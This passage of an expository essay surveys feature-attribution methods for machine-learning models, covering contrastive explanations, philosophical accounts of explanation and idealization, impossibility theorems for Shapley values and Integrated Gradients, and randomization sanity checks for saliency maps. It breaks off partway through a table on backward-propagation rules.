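Philosophers call the alternative that did not happen the foil. Foils are especially important for language models because each next-word prediction has tens of thousands of alternatives. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the phrase "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient × Input usually gives the highest score to the word right before the prediction, here "from". "From" matters because it calls for a verb ending in -ing, but it supports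 "crying" and "walking" just as well.

Yin and Neubig therefore subtract the evidence for the foil. For occlusion, which they call erasure, the contrastive score of word i is

[q(t | x) − q(t | x without i)] − [q(f | x) − q(f | x without i)]

where q is the model's output for a word, t is the predicted word and f is the foil. Here is how this works with invented numbers:

| Erased word | Drop in "barking" | Drop in "crying" | Drop in "walking" | "Barking" rather than "crying" | "Barking" rather than "walking" |
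|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| stop | 1.0 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The most important word is "from" for the plain prediction, "dog" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking". One method produced all three rankings from the same runs of the model, and none is wrong. A contrastive score is an ordinary erasure score for a different output, the difference q(t) − q(f).

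Yin and Neubig tested the approach on 12 sets from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs whose two sentences differ in one grammatical detail. After "Many teenagers were helping", for example, "themselves" is correct and "herself" is the foil, and a simple rule marks "teenagers" as the evidence. On GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, contrastive scores matched the marked words better overall than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. But the rules mark the words a grammarian would point to, and the model may rely on others, so the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

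They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an attribution, 64.0% with Gradient × Input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. They were right 63.1% of the time with erasure and 64.6% with contrastive erasure. The contrastive scores fit the task of choosing between two words, but they raised accuracy only about a point and a half above the ordinary versions. The students' opinions changed much more than their accuracy, as they found erasure useful in 46.5% of cases and contrastive erasure in 64.9%.

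Jacovi and colleagues use the foil to select the part of the model's hidden representation that matters for the contrast. A classifier's last layer scores each class by a weighted sum of the entries in a hidden vector h. If w_P and w_Q are the weights for the predicted class and the foil, only the part of h along u = w_P − w_Q affects the choice between them, because any change perpendicular to u moves both scores equally. They remove a word or a concept, keep only the part of h along u, and measure the change in p_P/(p_P + p_Q), the predicted class's share of the two classes' combined probability. As a check, they trained a model on texts with planted tokens that gave away the label. The method ranked the planted tokens and the matching foils highest.

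They then studied a model that sorts short biographies into 27 professions. Removing information about gender changed the share by 0.804 for paralegals with attorney as the foil. For every other predicted profession, the largest change with any foil was 0.225 or less. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. Masking names and pronouns lowered the share for paralegals by about 10.5 percentage points against attorney, but by 0.02 points against composer. So an auditor who asks whether names and pronouns affect paralegal predictions could get a yes or a no depending on the foil, and an average over all foils could hide the large effect against attorney.

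An attribution may have an implicit foil even when none is stated. In a few examples of model errors, Jacovi and colleagues found that the ordinary explanation usually matched the contrastive one whose foil was the correct label. Two methods may therefore conflict because their implicit foils differ, which favors the view that they answer different questions. But methods can still differ when the foil is explicit. Yin and Neubig built contrastive versions of three methods, and these calculate different quantities for the same prediction and foil, so the remaining conflict is over what makes a feature relevant.

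### Can anything explain anything?

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that van Fraassen places no adequate limits on the relevance relation. In their main example, as Lloyd and Anderson recount it, the topic is that John F. Kennedy died on November 22, 1963, the contrast class is his dying on the other days of that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets then counts as a relevant answer. Kitcher and Salmon conclude that without limits, any true statement can be the only explanation of any other in some context.

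The distinct-questions view faces the same objection, since every attribution procedure, however arbitrary, gives the correct answer to some question.

Lloyd and Anderson think that Kitcher and Salmon misread van Fraassen, and they credit Alan Richardson with spotting the mistake. On van Fraassen's account, accepted science first determines which factors could be relevant, and the questioner's interests then select among them. Astrology is not accepted science, so the question about Kennedy should be rejected. Kitcher and Salmon foresee this kind of reply and argue that once van Fraassen adds the limits he needs, he must admit that theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting the phenomena, which he would not accept. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) also criticizes the idea that context selects the relevance relation on which the truth of an explanation depends.

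Limits on relevance are easier to find for attributions than for Kennedy's death, because anyone with access to the model can change the input and run it again. The model f takes the place of accepted science, and an answer must at least depend on f. If a procedure would return the same scores whatever the model had learned, those scores don't explain a prediction, just as the positions of the planets don't explain Kennedy's death. A heatmap that only traces the outlines in a photograph fails this requirement, however convincing it looks. Researchers can check for such failures by randomizing the model's weights and seeing whether the scores change.

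This limit rules out only the most permissive version of the distinct-questions view. It is weak because useless scores can satisfy it. For example, multiplying each component of the gradient by a random number gives useless scores that still depend on f. Conditional Shapley values also satisfy the limit because they change with the model, but they can credit a feature that the model ignores, as with the 0.4 for x₂ when f = x₁. Anyone who considers the 0.4 a mistake needs a stricter limit.

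### Interventions on the input and on the world

James Woodward's theory of causation offers one account of explanation. As Fleisher (2022) summarizes it in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, X is a cause of Y if a surgical change to X produces a specific change in Y across a variety of circumstances. Woodward calls the change to X an intervention, and it can affect Y only through X. Explaining Y then means showing how Y would have differed under interventions on its causes.

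Replacing one entry in a model's input with a baseline value is an intervention on that entry. Marginal removal also intervenes, but it picks the new value at random. The gradient describes the effect of a very small intervention. LIME makes many interventions on several features at once and summarizes the results in a linear model. Conditional removal doesn't fit this pattern, because its scores also reflect what one feature's value implies about the others.

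With images, it can be unclear what an intervention acts on. A gray patch over a dog changes only the pixels beneath it, but it both removes the dog and adds a square with sharp edges. If the output falls, either change could be the reason.

Janzing and colleagues use causal reasoning of this kind to defend marginal removal. They distinguish a quantity in the world, such as a person's income, from the number that enters the model. A person's real income may affect their real savings, but typing a different income into the application form does not alter the entry for savings. So if someone sets the entries in a group S to the values x_S, the remaining entries, X_R, keep their usual distribution:

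E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Here "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the values from outside instead of observing them. The right-hand side is marginal removal, whereas conditional removal uses E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

One reply is that many users care about the real-world quantity that an input represents. Suppose a model computes f = 3 × income + savings, and each additional unit of income leads people to save half a unit more. Changing the income entry by one unit raises the output by 3, while an actual raise of one unit increases it by 3.5. If the model instead computes f = savings, the two effects are 0 and 0.5. Income is then still relevant to an applicant who wants a better score, even though the model doesn't use the income entry.

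Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, similarly separates questions about how an explanation represents the model from questions about how the model's features relate to the world. She discusses counterfactual explanations, which describe small changes that would reverse a decision. In her view, these explanations may ignore the dependence between features when they are meant to help people understand the model, but not when they are meant to advise people on what to do. The same reasoning applies to attributions.

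This reply limits the argument of Janzing and colleagues without refuting it. They are right about interventions on the input, and an auditor needs to know about these to tell whether the model uses a certain field. The reply also doesn't justify conditional removal, since a correlation between income and savings doesn't show that a raise would increase savings.

Marginal removal combines feature values that never occur together, and a complex model may behave strangely on these combinations. The resulting score correctly averages the model's responses, but some of those responses may never affect anyone. How much they matter depends on the explanation's purpose: a great deal to someone testing how the model handles faulty data, but much less to an applicant.

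### Explanations as idealized models

Even an attribution based on the right intervention simplifies the model, and some critics think this alone disqualifies it as an explanation. LIME's linear model computes a different function from the neural network it is meant to explain, and it sometimes makes different predictions. The critics infer that methods like LIME produce rationalizations instead of explanations. Fleisher, who calls this the rationalization objection, accepts both premises but rejects the inference, because scientists routinely learn from models that are false.

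Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as if they did not interact. The law is wrong about every real gas, yet it helps students understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Philosophers call such a deliberate misrepresentation an idealization. Fleisher holds that LIME's linear models have three benefits typical of idealizations. They are simple enough to grasp. They "flag" features that make no difference, much as the gas law sets the effect of molecular interactions to zero. They also leave out some real influences to isolate the pattern that interests the user. Similarly, a biological model of food sharing among vampire bats assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, because this isolates the long-term benefit of returning favors.

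Simplicity by itself is weak evidence that a model is a good idealization. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, another chapter of his book, van Fraassen holds that simplicity gives people a reason to use a theory but not to think it true. Fleisher agrees that a mere mistake can also be simple, and he treats the three benefits as evidence only when the model also predicts well.

The second and third benefits are in tension. A low score may mean that a feature makes no difference, or that it makes a real difference which the method ignores by design. Fleisher acknowledges that a feature LIME treats as unimportant could change the decision if it changed enough. The same is true of the job in the credit example, which the gradient scores 0.

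Fleisher's account allows for conflicting attributions but doesn't resolve the conflict. Physicists use both the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation, which adds terms for molecular interactions, and they know when the simpler law is good enough. Users of attributions rarely have this information. In the credit example, for instance, a user can't tell from the slopes of 0 and 2 for the job which range of job tenure each one fits. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a conference abstract with the same argument, adds that the choice of method should depend partly on which idealizations suit the audience.

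Fleisher's defense shows that a false explanation model can be a good one, but we still have to find out which ones are good. He doesn't claim that current methods succeed. He mentions that LIME and SHAP may rank different features as the most important for the same decision, and counts this among the reasons to worry that the methods often produce poorly supported models. He leaves the problem to future work, where he expects philosophical research on confirmation and on choosing between rival theories to help.

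### Separating idealization from deception

Sullivan contrasts the ideal gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while letting nitrogen from farms travel much farther. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the limit was later dropped. Both models contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone doesn't distinguish them.

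Her framework, SIDEs, has four stages. Researchers first state the purpose of the explanation, then the kind of idealization they are using and why it suits that purpose. Next they turn its standards into rules they can test. Finally, they check whether the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits. An idealization fails if it falls short at any stage, or if the stages don't fit together.

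For LIME and SHAP, Sullivan assumes the standard of minimalist idealization, which the philosopher Michael Strevens developed. It permits a model to distort only what makes no difference to the result. She considers three ways to test this. The "map" rule requires the explanation model e and the original model b to give the same output for every input. The "elimination" rule applies to single decisions:

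b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that e treats as irrelevant

or, in words, removing features that supposedly don't matter must leave the decision unchanged. A third, weaker rule requires only that one of the others holds with a high enough probability.

Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP fail the map rule and the elimination rule. For the map rule, she cites an experiment in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the original model and LIME often did worse. She knows of no experiment that tests the elimination rule, so she infers that failure from work in which researchers hid a model's most important feature from both methods, and from evidence that small changes to the input can greatly change the scores.

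This finding deserves less weight than an experimental result because it includes no new measurements and assumes that the methods are intended to produce minimalist idealizations, an assumption Sullivan calls a working hypothesis. The map rule is also a harsh standard for LIME, which is designed to match the model only near one input.

The elimination rule is closer to what users want, but its result depends on how a feature is removed. Suppose a bank approves applicants with at least 3 points, and one applicant has 5. The gradient gives the applicant's job an attribution of 0, so the rule requires that removing the job leave the approval in place. If removal means setting the job to zero years, the applicant drops to 1 point and the bank refuses the loan, so the gradient fails. If removal means setting it to one year, the applicant keeps all 5 points and the gradient passes. Attribution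 methods often differ in this same choice of removal, but the rule can still expose a bad explanation once the user has decided what removal should mean.

Sullivan also suggests using several methods together. Chemists use both valence bond and molecular orbital models of molecules, although their assumptions conflict, because each captures something the other misses. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations could complement each other in the same way, so that no single method has to meet every standard. Using several methods also gives some protection against manipulation, since an attack designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, though attacks on SHAP did affect LIME. Sullivan admits that this approach needs a rule for weighing conflicting results, and that several explanations at once may confuse people, so it may be useful only to engineers who audit models. It also assumes that each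 method captures a real aspect of the model, so a method that fails the minimum limit on relevance adds nothing.

Explanatory pragmatism, which Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson proposed for medical AI in 2022, starts with what the recipient understands, the last stage of Sullivan's framework. They argue that how explainable something is depends on whether a particular audience can draw the inferences it needs for its purposes. A developer and a patient may therefore need different attributions for the same prediction. Their account also implies that an attribution can fail even if every number in it is correct, because its audience may draw the wrong conclusion.

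Pragmatism of this sort still requires explanations to be accurate. Fleisher, who also treats explanation as communication with an audience, argues that if a bank tells an applicant that a low income led to the refusal, the low income must really have led to it.

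## Mathematical limits on what an attribution tells its user

The bank's applicant may receive an accurate attribution and still not learn whether a higher income would have helped. This is a downstream question, meaning something the user wants to learn or decide using the scores. Several theorems describe when correctly calculated scores are not enough to answer such questions.

### Two models with the same score

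Two models, f and g, each have a single feature, x. The first is f(x) = x. The second, g(x), equals 3x up to x = 1/2 and 2 − x above that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, both outputs go from 0 to 1. A complete method's scores must add up to the change in output, so the only feature gets a score of 1 in both models. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.9.

Integrated Gradients misses this difference because it averages the slope along the path. The slope of g is 3 on the first half and −1 on the second, which averages to 1, the same as for f. The plain gradient at the input is 1 for f and −1 for g, so it distinguishes the models, but it isn't complete.

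Suppose a user sees only the output and the score, and has to advise someone whether to increase x. The user sees the same numbers for both models, so any fixed rule gives the same advice for both and is wrong for one of them. Randomizing doesn't help, because a user who recommends an increase with probability p is right with probability p for f and 1 − p for g. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if the user had never seen the score.

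In this example, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all return 1, so a user who takes agreement as a sign of reliability would be reassured for no good reason.

### The theorem for complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the same thing happens with any number of features. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. If B is a random draw from the baseline distribution, completeness means that the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(B)]. Linearity concerns models without interactions, which are sums of one-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). For such a model, a linear method gives feature j the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. Together, the two properties determine the score:

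φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Bⱼ)]

Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values have both properties. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, because they aren't complete. It also doesn't apply to conditional Shapley values, because they can credit a feature missing from the formula when features are correlated.

The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models. Roughly, the class must contain models that behave in a chosen way near the input and then bend farther from it, so that the total change from the baseline stays the same. This is what g does between 0 and 1/2. Piecewise linear functions are flexible enough, and neural networks easily meet the condition. Linear models don't, because a linear model's slope is the same everywhere and equals the score divided by the distance from the baseline.

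The baseline matters too, because some of it must lie outside the neighborhood the user is asking about. In the example, a baseline of 0.9 would give scores of 0.1 for f and −0.1 for g, which have the correct signs. But the attribution would then be only the difference between the model's outputs at two nearby points.

### What "no better than random guessing" means

Bilodeau and colleagues treat using an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user must decide from the scores which of two statements about the model's behavior near the input is true. The test's sensitivity is the probability that it detects a behavior when the model has it, and its specificity is the probability that it reports no such behavior when the model lacks it. Each is a worst-case figure, calculated for the model that makes it lowest.

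Someone who ignores the scores and says "yes" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. The theorem shows that no test based on a complete and linear attribution can do better, because

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

This applies to tasks such as checking whether an image classifier relies on a watermark, and to recourse, which means finding out what a person could change to get a better result. For example, an applicant may want to know how income affects the predicted probability of default. The credit example shows why attribution can fail at recourse. With a zero baseline, two years in the job get an attribution of 4, the same as if each year added 2 points, although small changes in tenure have no effect.

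The theorem does not imply that SHAP is right half the time on the models people use. A test can be useful and still count as random guessing. For example, if a feature's exact marginal Shapley value is not 0, the model must use that feature, but a value of 0 leaves open whether it does. As a test for use, the value therefore has a specificity of 1 and a worst-case sensitivity of 0, which add up to 1, just as they do for a coin toss.

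How often trained models behave like g is an empirical question. Bilodeau and colleagues report that the problem also appears in neural networks trained on real data, not only in functions constructed for a proof.

The theorem concerns what users can infer from the scores. It applies to the neighborhood the user cares about, whereas the no free lunch theorem guarantees only that a bad neighborhood exists somewhere. Later summaries sometimes misstate the theorem. According to Sarpong and Commey, it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable. But Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, and methods that satisfy both can agree perfectly, as they do for f and g.

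### Running the model instead

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also shows that once the user has defined the task, simply evaluating the model many times can work better than complicated attribution methods. In the example, running each model at 1.1 is enough to find out what an increase of 0.1 would do.

To answer a question about a whole range of inputs, the user needs a limit on how fast the output can change, known as a Lipschitz bound. Suppose the user knows that the output of g changes by at most 3 per unit of x, and wants to know whether it stays above 0.5 for every x between 0.9 and 1.1. A single run at x = 1 is enough, because the output there is 1 and no point in the range is more than 0.1 away, so the output can't fall below 0.7. Without the bound, the output could drop sharply between any two points the user tried. Adding the bound to the attribution would still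 not distinguish f from g, because both functions satisfy the bound and have the same score.

Direct evaluation takes far more model runs when many features can change together. Trying ten values of each feature in every combination takes 100 runs for two features and 10 billion for ten. A question about one feature takes only ten runs if the others stay fixed. Direct evaluation is therefore practical for an applicant asking about income alone, but not for someone who wants to test every combination of pixels in an image.

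### When an explanation narrows down the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, measure how much an explanation reveals about the model beyond its prediction, without assuming a particular task. They start with a set of functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows. The prediction at the input x₀ leaves only the functions with the same output as the model there, and the explanation leaves only those that also have the same explanation as the model. An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one more function, and informative if it makes the remaining set less complex.

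Their measure of complexity is Rademacher complexity, which is how well a set of functions can fit random labels. One draws n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, gives each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and finds the function in the set that matches the labels best. The complexity of the set F is the average result:

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over h in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since there may be no best function. The complexity is 0 for a set with only one function and high for a set that can fit any labels.

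In the one-feature example, a user who sees an output of 1 and a score of 1 can infer only that the output at the baseline is 0. The outputs at the input and the baseline determine the model completely if the user knows it is linear, but they imply almost nothing about its output elsewhere if it could be any smooth function.

This standard is stricter than faithfulness. As Günther and colleagues point out, an "explanation" that repeats the model's prediction is perfectly faithful but trivial, because the user already knew the prediction. The gradient of a decision tree is hardly more informative. A tree's output is constant except at its decision boundaries, so the gradient is almost always 0. Learning that it is 0 at x₀ rules out only the trees that have a boundary exactly there.

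They find that common explanations are uninformative when the user knows little about the model but informative when the user knows the model is simple.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any bounded differentiable function, or any bounded polynomial | Linear, a polynomial with limited degree and coefficients, or a function with limits on both its slope and how fast the slope changes |
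| Marginal SHAP | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth, if n is large enough |

The proof for gradients takes the function that best fits the random labels and changes it only in a tiny region around x₀ to give it the required gradient. Its values at the labeled points stay the same, so knowing the gradient doesn't reduce how well the set can fit the random labels.

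The argument is harder to make for SHAP because SHAP also depends on the model's behavior far from x₀. But marginal SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A deep tree can isolate each labeled point in a region so small that it contains no such input. The tree can then fit all the labels and still produce the required scores.

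The result for sums of one-feature trees is surprising because SHAP correctly recovers each feature's contribution in these models, measured from its average. But a user who knows that an income of 40,000 adds two points can't infer what an income of 41,000 would add if the tree's output could jump anywhere between the two.

A guarantee can also make an explanation informative. Günther and colleagues consider gradients that a developer certifies as locally stable, meaning that within a radius r of the input, the gradients at any two points differ by at most δ times the distance between them. This guarantee makes gradients informative for all functions whose slopes have a known bound. For example, the gradient of g at x = 1 is −1. If the slope changes by at most 2 per unit within a radius of 0.3, increasing x by 0.1 lowers the output by between 0.09 and 0.11. Without the guarantee, the gradient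 doesn't determine the effect of any step, however small.

These results hold for every function in the given class. However, Günther and colleagues go too far when they conclude that local explanations of complex models provide no "tangible information whatsoever". A nonzero marginal Shapley value still shows that the model uses the feature, even though the trees that remain possible can fit random labels as well as before. Conversely, an explanation counts as informative if it reduces the complexity by any amount, even if the reduction is irrelevant to what the user wants to know.

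### Are Shapley values a measure of importance?

Much of the appeal of Shapley values is that they are the only way to divide a total among players that satisfies three axioms: players who always contribute the same amount as each other get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets 0, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares for each. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that the third axiom, additivity, suits additive models but has little justification for others. Without additivity, Shapley values are no longer the only division that satisfies the remaining axioms.

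One of their examples is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of 0. Every feature then gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. For instance, if f = x₁x₂ and the input is (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5. But adding one unit to x₁ raises the output by 0.1, while adding one unit to x₂ raises it by 10. The equal split reflects the fact that replacing either feature with its average reduces the output to 0, but it doesn't help a user decide which feature to change.

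Another example, similar to the functions f and g, uses the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and a Shapley value of 2. This output is the model's maximum, so any change in x would lower it, although a user might take the high positive Shapley value as a reason to raise x further.

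Under conditional removal, the scores also depend on how many copies of a feature the data contain. Kumar and colleagues show this algebraically, and the product model provides an example. At (1, 1), the output is 1 and each feature scores 1/2. If x₂ appears twice in the data under different names, there are six orders in which the three features can be added. In four of them, x₁ comes after at least one copy of x₂ and raises the output from 0 to 1. Its score is therefore 2/3, and each copy scores 1/6. Together, the copies score 1/3, less than the 1/2 that x₂ scored alone, although the model's outputs are the same for every person in the data. If one copy is a sensitive trait and the other a seemingly neutral proxy, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different numbers.

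Marginal removal gives no credit to a copy that the model doesn't use, but Kumar and colleagues don't consider it a solution, because it relies on unrealistic inputs. If a third feature is always the product of the first two, for instance, marginal removal creates inputs where it isn't. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal removal a catch-22.

They also question Shapley values' comparison of the output f(x) with the average output, which may be a value that nobody has. If half of all applicants have a credit score of 0 and half have 5, few people would ask why an applicant got 5 rather than 2.5.

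None of these examples involves a miscalculation. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of importance, and that researchers should instead develop methods for specific uses. That advice is compatible with the distinct-questions view, but it removes the main reason for using Shapley values by default.

### Features that are logically irrelevant

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva go further, arguing that Shapley values measure importance incorrectly even when calculated exactly. They define importance logically. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing their values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed. Otherwise it is irrelevant.

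*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. The following invented model has this property. It has two features, each either 0 or 1, and all four inputs are equally likely.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees this output, so x₁ is relevant. Fixing x₂ = 1 doesn't guarantee it, and x₂ isn't needed once x₁ is fixed, so x₂ is irrelevant.

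The average output is 1.5 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x₁ is known, and 0.5 when only x₂ is known. Adding x₁ first changes the expected output by −0.5, and adding it second changes it by +0.5, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding x₂ first changes the expected output by −1, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is −0.5. The Shapley values therefore give all the credit to x₂, even though fixing x₁ guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of x₂.

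The outputs needn't be this unusual. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in functions whose inputs and outputs are all true or false. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to how Shapley values average over all sets of features, including some that should not count toward a feature's importance, and calls the whole concept "fundamentally flawed".

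A defender of Shapley values can reply that sufficiency and average contribution are different properties. The score of −0.5 correctly reflects that learning x₂ = 1 lowers the expected output for someone who doesn't know x₁. Logical relevance also has weaknesses, because it considers every possible combination of values, including ones that never occur, and doesn't measure how much a feature matters. In a network where some extreme combination can make almost any pixel decisive, most pixels could count as relevant.

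This reply rebuts the claim that Shapley values are wrong in general, but it requires accepting that they don't show which features guarantee a decision. A user who sees the label "feature importance" could easily assume that they do. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a different score that respects relevance, and they expect it to be efficient to compute for some models, such as decision trees.

### How the two sides read the theorems

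People who think that disagreeing methods answer different questions can take these results as a reason to state the question. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves write that understanding a black box is "not well defined without a concrete downstream task". The scores for f and g correctly describe the change from the baseline, and the mistake is using them to predict the effect of a small increase.

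Critics of attribution can take the same results as proof that the usual answers are uninformative. Günther and colleagues write that explaining arbitrarily complex functions through explanations of single inputs is "doomed to fail". They think the whole setup is flawed, so switching methods won't help.

The theorems support the view that the methods answer different questions, insofar as they don't show that any method miscalculates. But they also weaken the advice to pick the method that fits the question, because neither Integrated Gradients nor marginal SHAP is guaranteed to fit a question about small changes near the input. And once users have stated the question precisely enough to choose a method, they can often run the model on the relevant inputs and skip the attribution.

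Attributions may still be useful when there are too many inputs to try. Nobody can test every combination of pixels in a photograph, but a heatmap might help a user choose which regions to cover first. The heatmap only has to be right often enough to save work, and worst-case theorems don't rule that out.

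## Randomization tests for methods that ignore the model

The theorems about Integrated Gradients and Shapley values concern scores that depend on the model, but several popular image methods produce heatmaps that barely depend on it. These heatmaps stay nearly the same when someone replaces much of what a network has learned with random numbers, so they can't explain its predictions. When such a heatmap conflicts with another attribution, different questions about the trained model can't account for the conflict, because the heatmap hardly describes that model. Such conflicts are the strongest evidence that some disagreement is error.

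### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed two tests. For the first, they took Inception v3, a network that recognizes objects in photographs, and computed heatmaps with several methods. They replaced the weights closest to the output with random numbers, computed the heatmaps again and compared them with the originals. They repeated this one block of layers at a time, moving toward the input, until after 17 steps they had erased everything the network had learned. In a variant, they randomized a single layer and left the others intact. They also tested smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

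The second test randomizes the labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing pictures, so that a 3 might be labeled a 7, and trained new networks on them. These networks memorized the wrong labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training pictures, but did no better than chance on new pictures. If a method gives similar heatmaps for such a network and for one trained on the true labels, its heatmaps don't reflect the relationship between pictures and labels.

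They measured the similarity of two heatmaps in four ways. The first two were Spearman's rank correlations, one using signed scores and the other using absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. The fourth was the correlation between histograms of edge directions in each part of the heatmap. To calibrate these measures, they compared the gradient heatmaps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

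The heatmaps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's heatmap by Grad-CAM's, did not change, no matter how many layers were randomized. On a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation produced almost the same heatmap with trained and random weights. When labels were shuffled, guided backpropagation's heatmaps for images of digits changed, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit and looked plausible.

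Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input had mixed results. The rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of randomization. A replication, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), also found that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients dropped to near zero once the last layer was random. In that study, DeepLIFT and every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to the randomization.

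In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that a bug in the original 2018 code kept the heatmaps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the early layers were random. Without the bug, randomizing those layers changes the heatmaps. The comparison of X-rays, which randomized every layer, may therefore overstate the similarity. But Sixt and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's heatmaps stay the same when the last layer is random, even though that layer determines which class the network predicts.

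### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that guided backpropagation heatmaps look like the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no trained model. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain the resemblance in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They prove that in a network with one layer of many random filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class it is meant to explain.

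A patch of two pixels with values (1, 0) shows why. Suppose the network has four filters with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A filter fires if its weighted sum over the patch is positive, so only the first two fire. The gradient is the sum of the firing filters, each multiplied by the weight that connects it to the class score. If those connecting weights are 2 and −2, the gradient is 2 × (1, 1) − 2 × (1, −1) = (0, 4), which looks nothing like the patch.

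Guided backpropagation discards the negative later weights, so a firing filter can only add to the result. With many filters, the remaining ones are a random sample of those that fired. Filters that fire on a patch resemble it on average, so the result does too. Here the average of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is (1, 0), which is the patch itself. The later weights affect only which filters are in the sample, so they hardly change the result.

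The reconstruction works well because filters in image networks cover only a few pixels each. In the experiments, 64 small filters gave a clearer picture than 70,000 units that each covered the whole image. DeconvNet, an older method, discards negative values in the backward pass but doesn't account for which filters fired. In the simple network, it returns noise. If the network also has max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small window, DeconvNet starts to reconstruct the image too, because the largest values mostly come from filters that fired.

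In a trained network, the reconstruction is only partial because many of the filters respond to edges but not to uniform areas. The result is a clean drawing of the object without its background, which is easy to mistake for a good explanation. Nie and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16, a widely used image network, classified it as a busby (a tall fur hat). The gradient heatmap changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet heatmaps hardly changed.

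Guided backpropagation may therefore address the question of which parts of the image get past the network's filters. This is a legitimate question, and the answer depends on some of the learned weights, but it has little to do with why the network chose one class over another.

### Why some backward rules lose the class

Many other methods also send scores backward by special rules, and Sixt and colleagues found that most of them ignore the later layers too. One common rule, z⁺, divides each unit's score among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use it. Under this rule, passing scores back through a layer multiplies them by a matrix with no negative entries.

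Suppose that every layer has two units and the matrix

A = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6],

where the semicolon separates the rows. An explanation of "cat" starts with the scores (1, 0) at the output, and an explanation of "dog" starts with (0, 1). For comparison, the last two columns use the same matrix with −0.4 in place of 0.4.

| Layers passed | "Cat", matrix A | "Dog", matrix A | "Cat", one negative entry | "Dog", one negative entry |
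|---|---|---|---|---|
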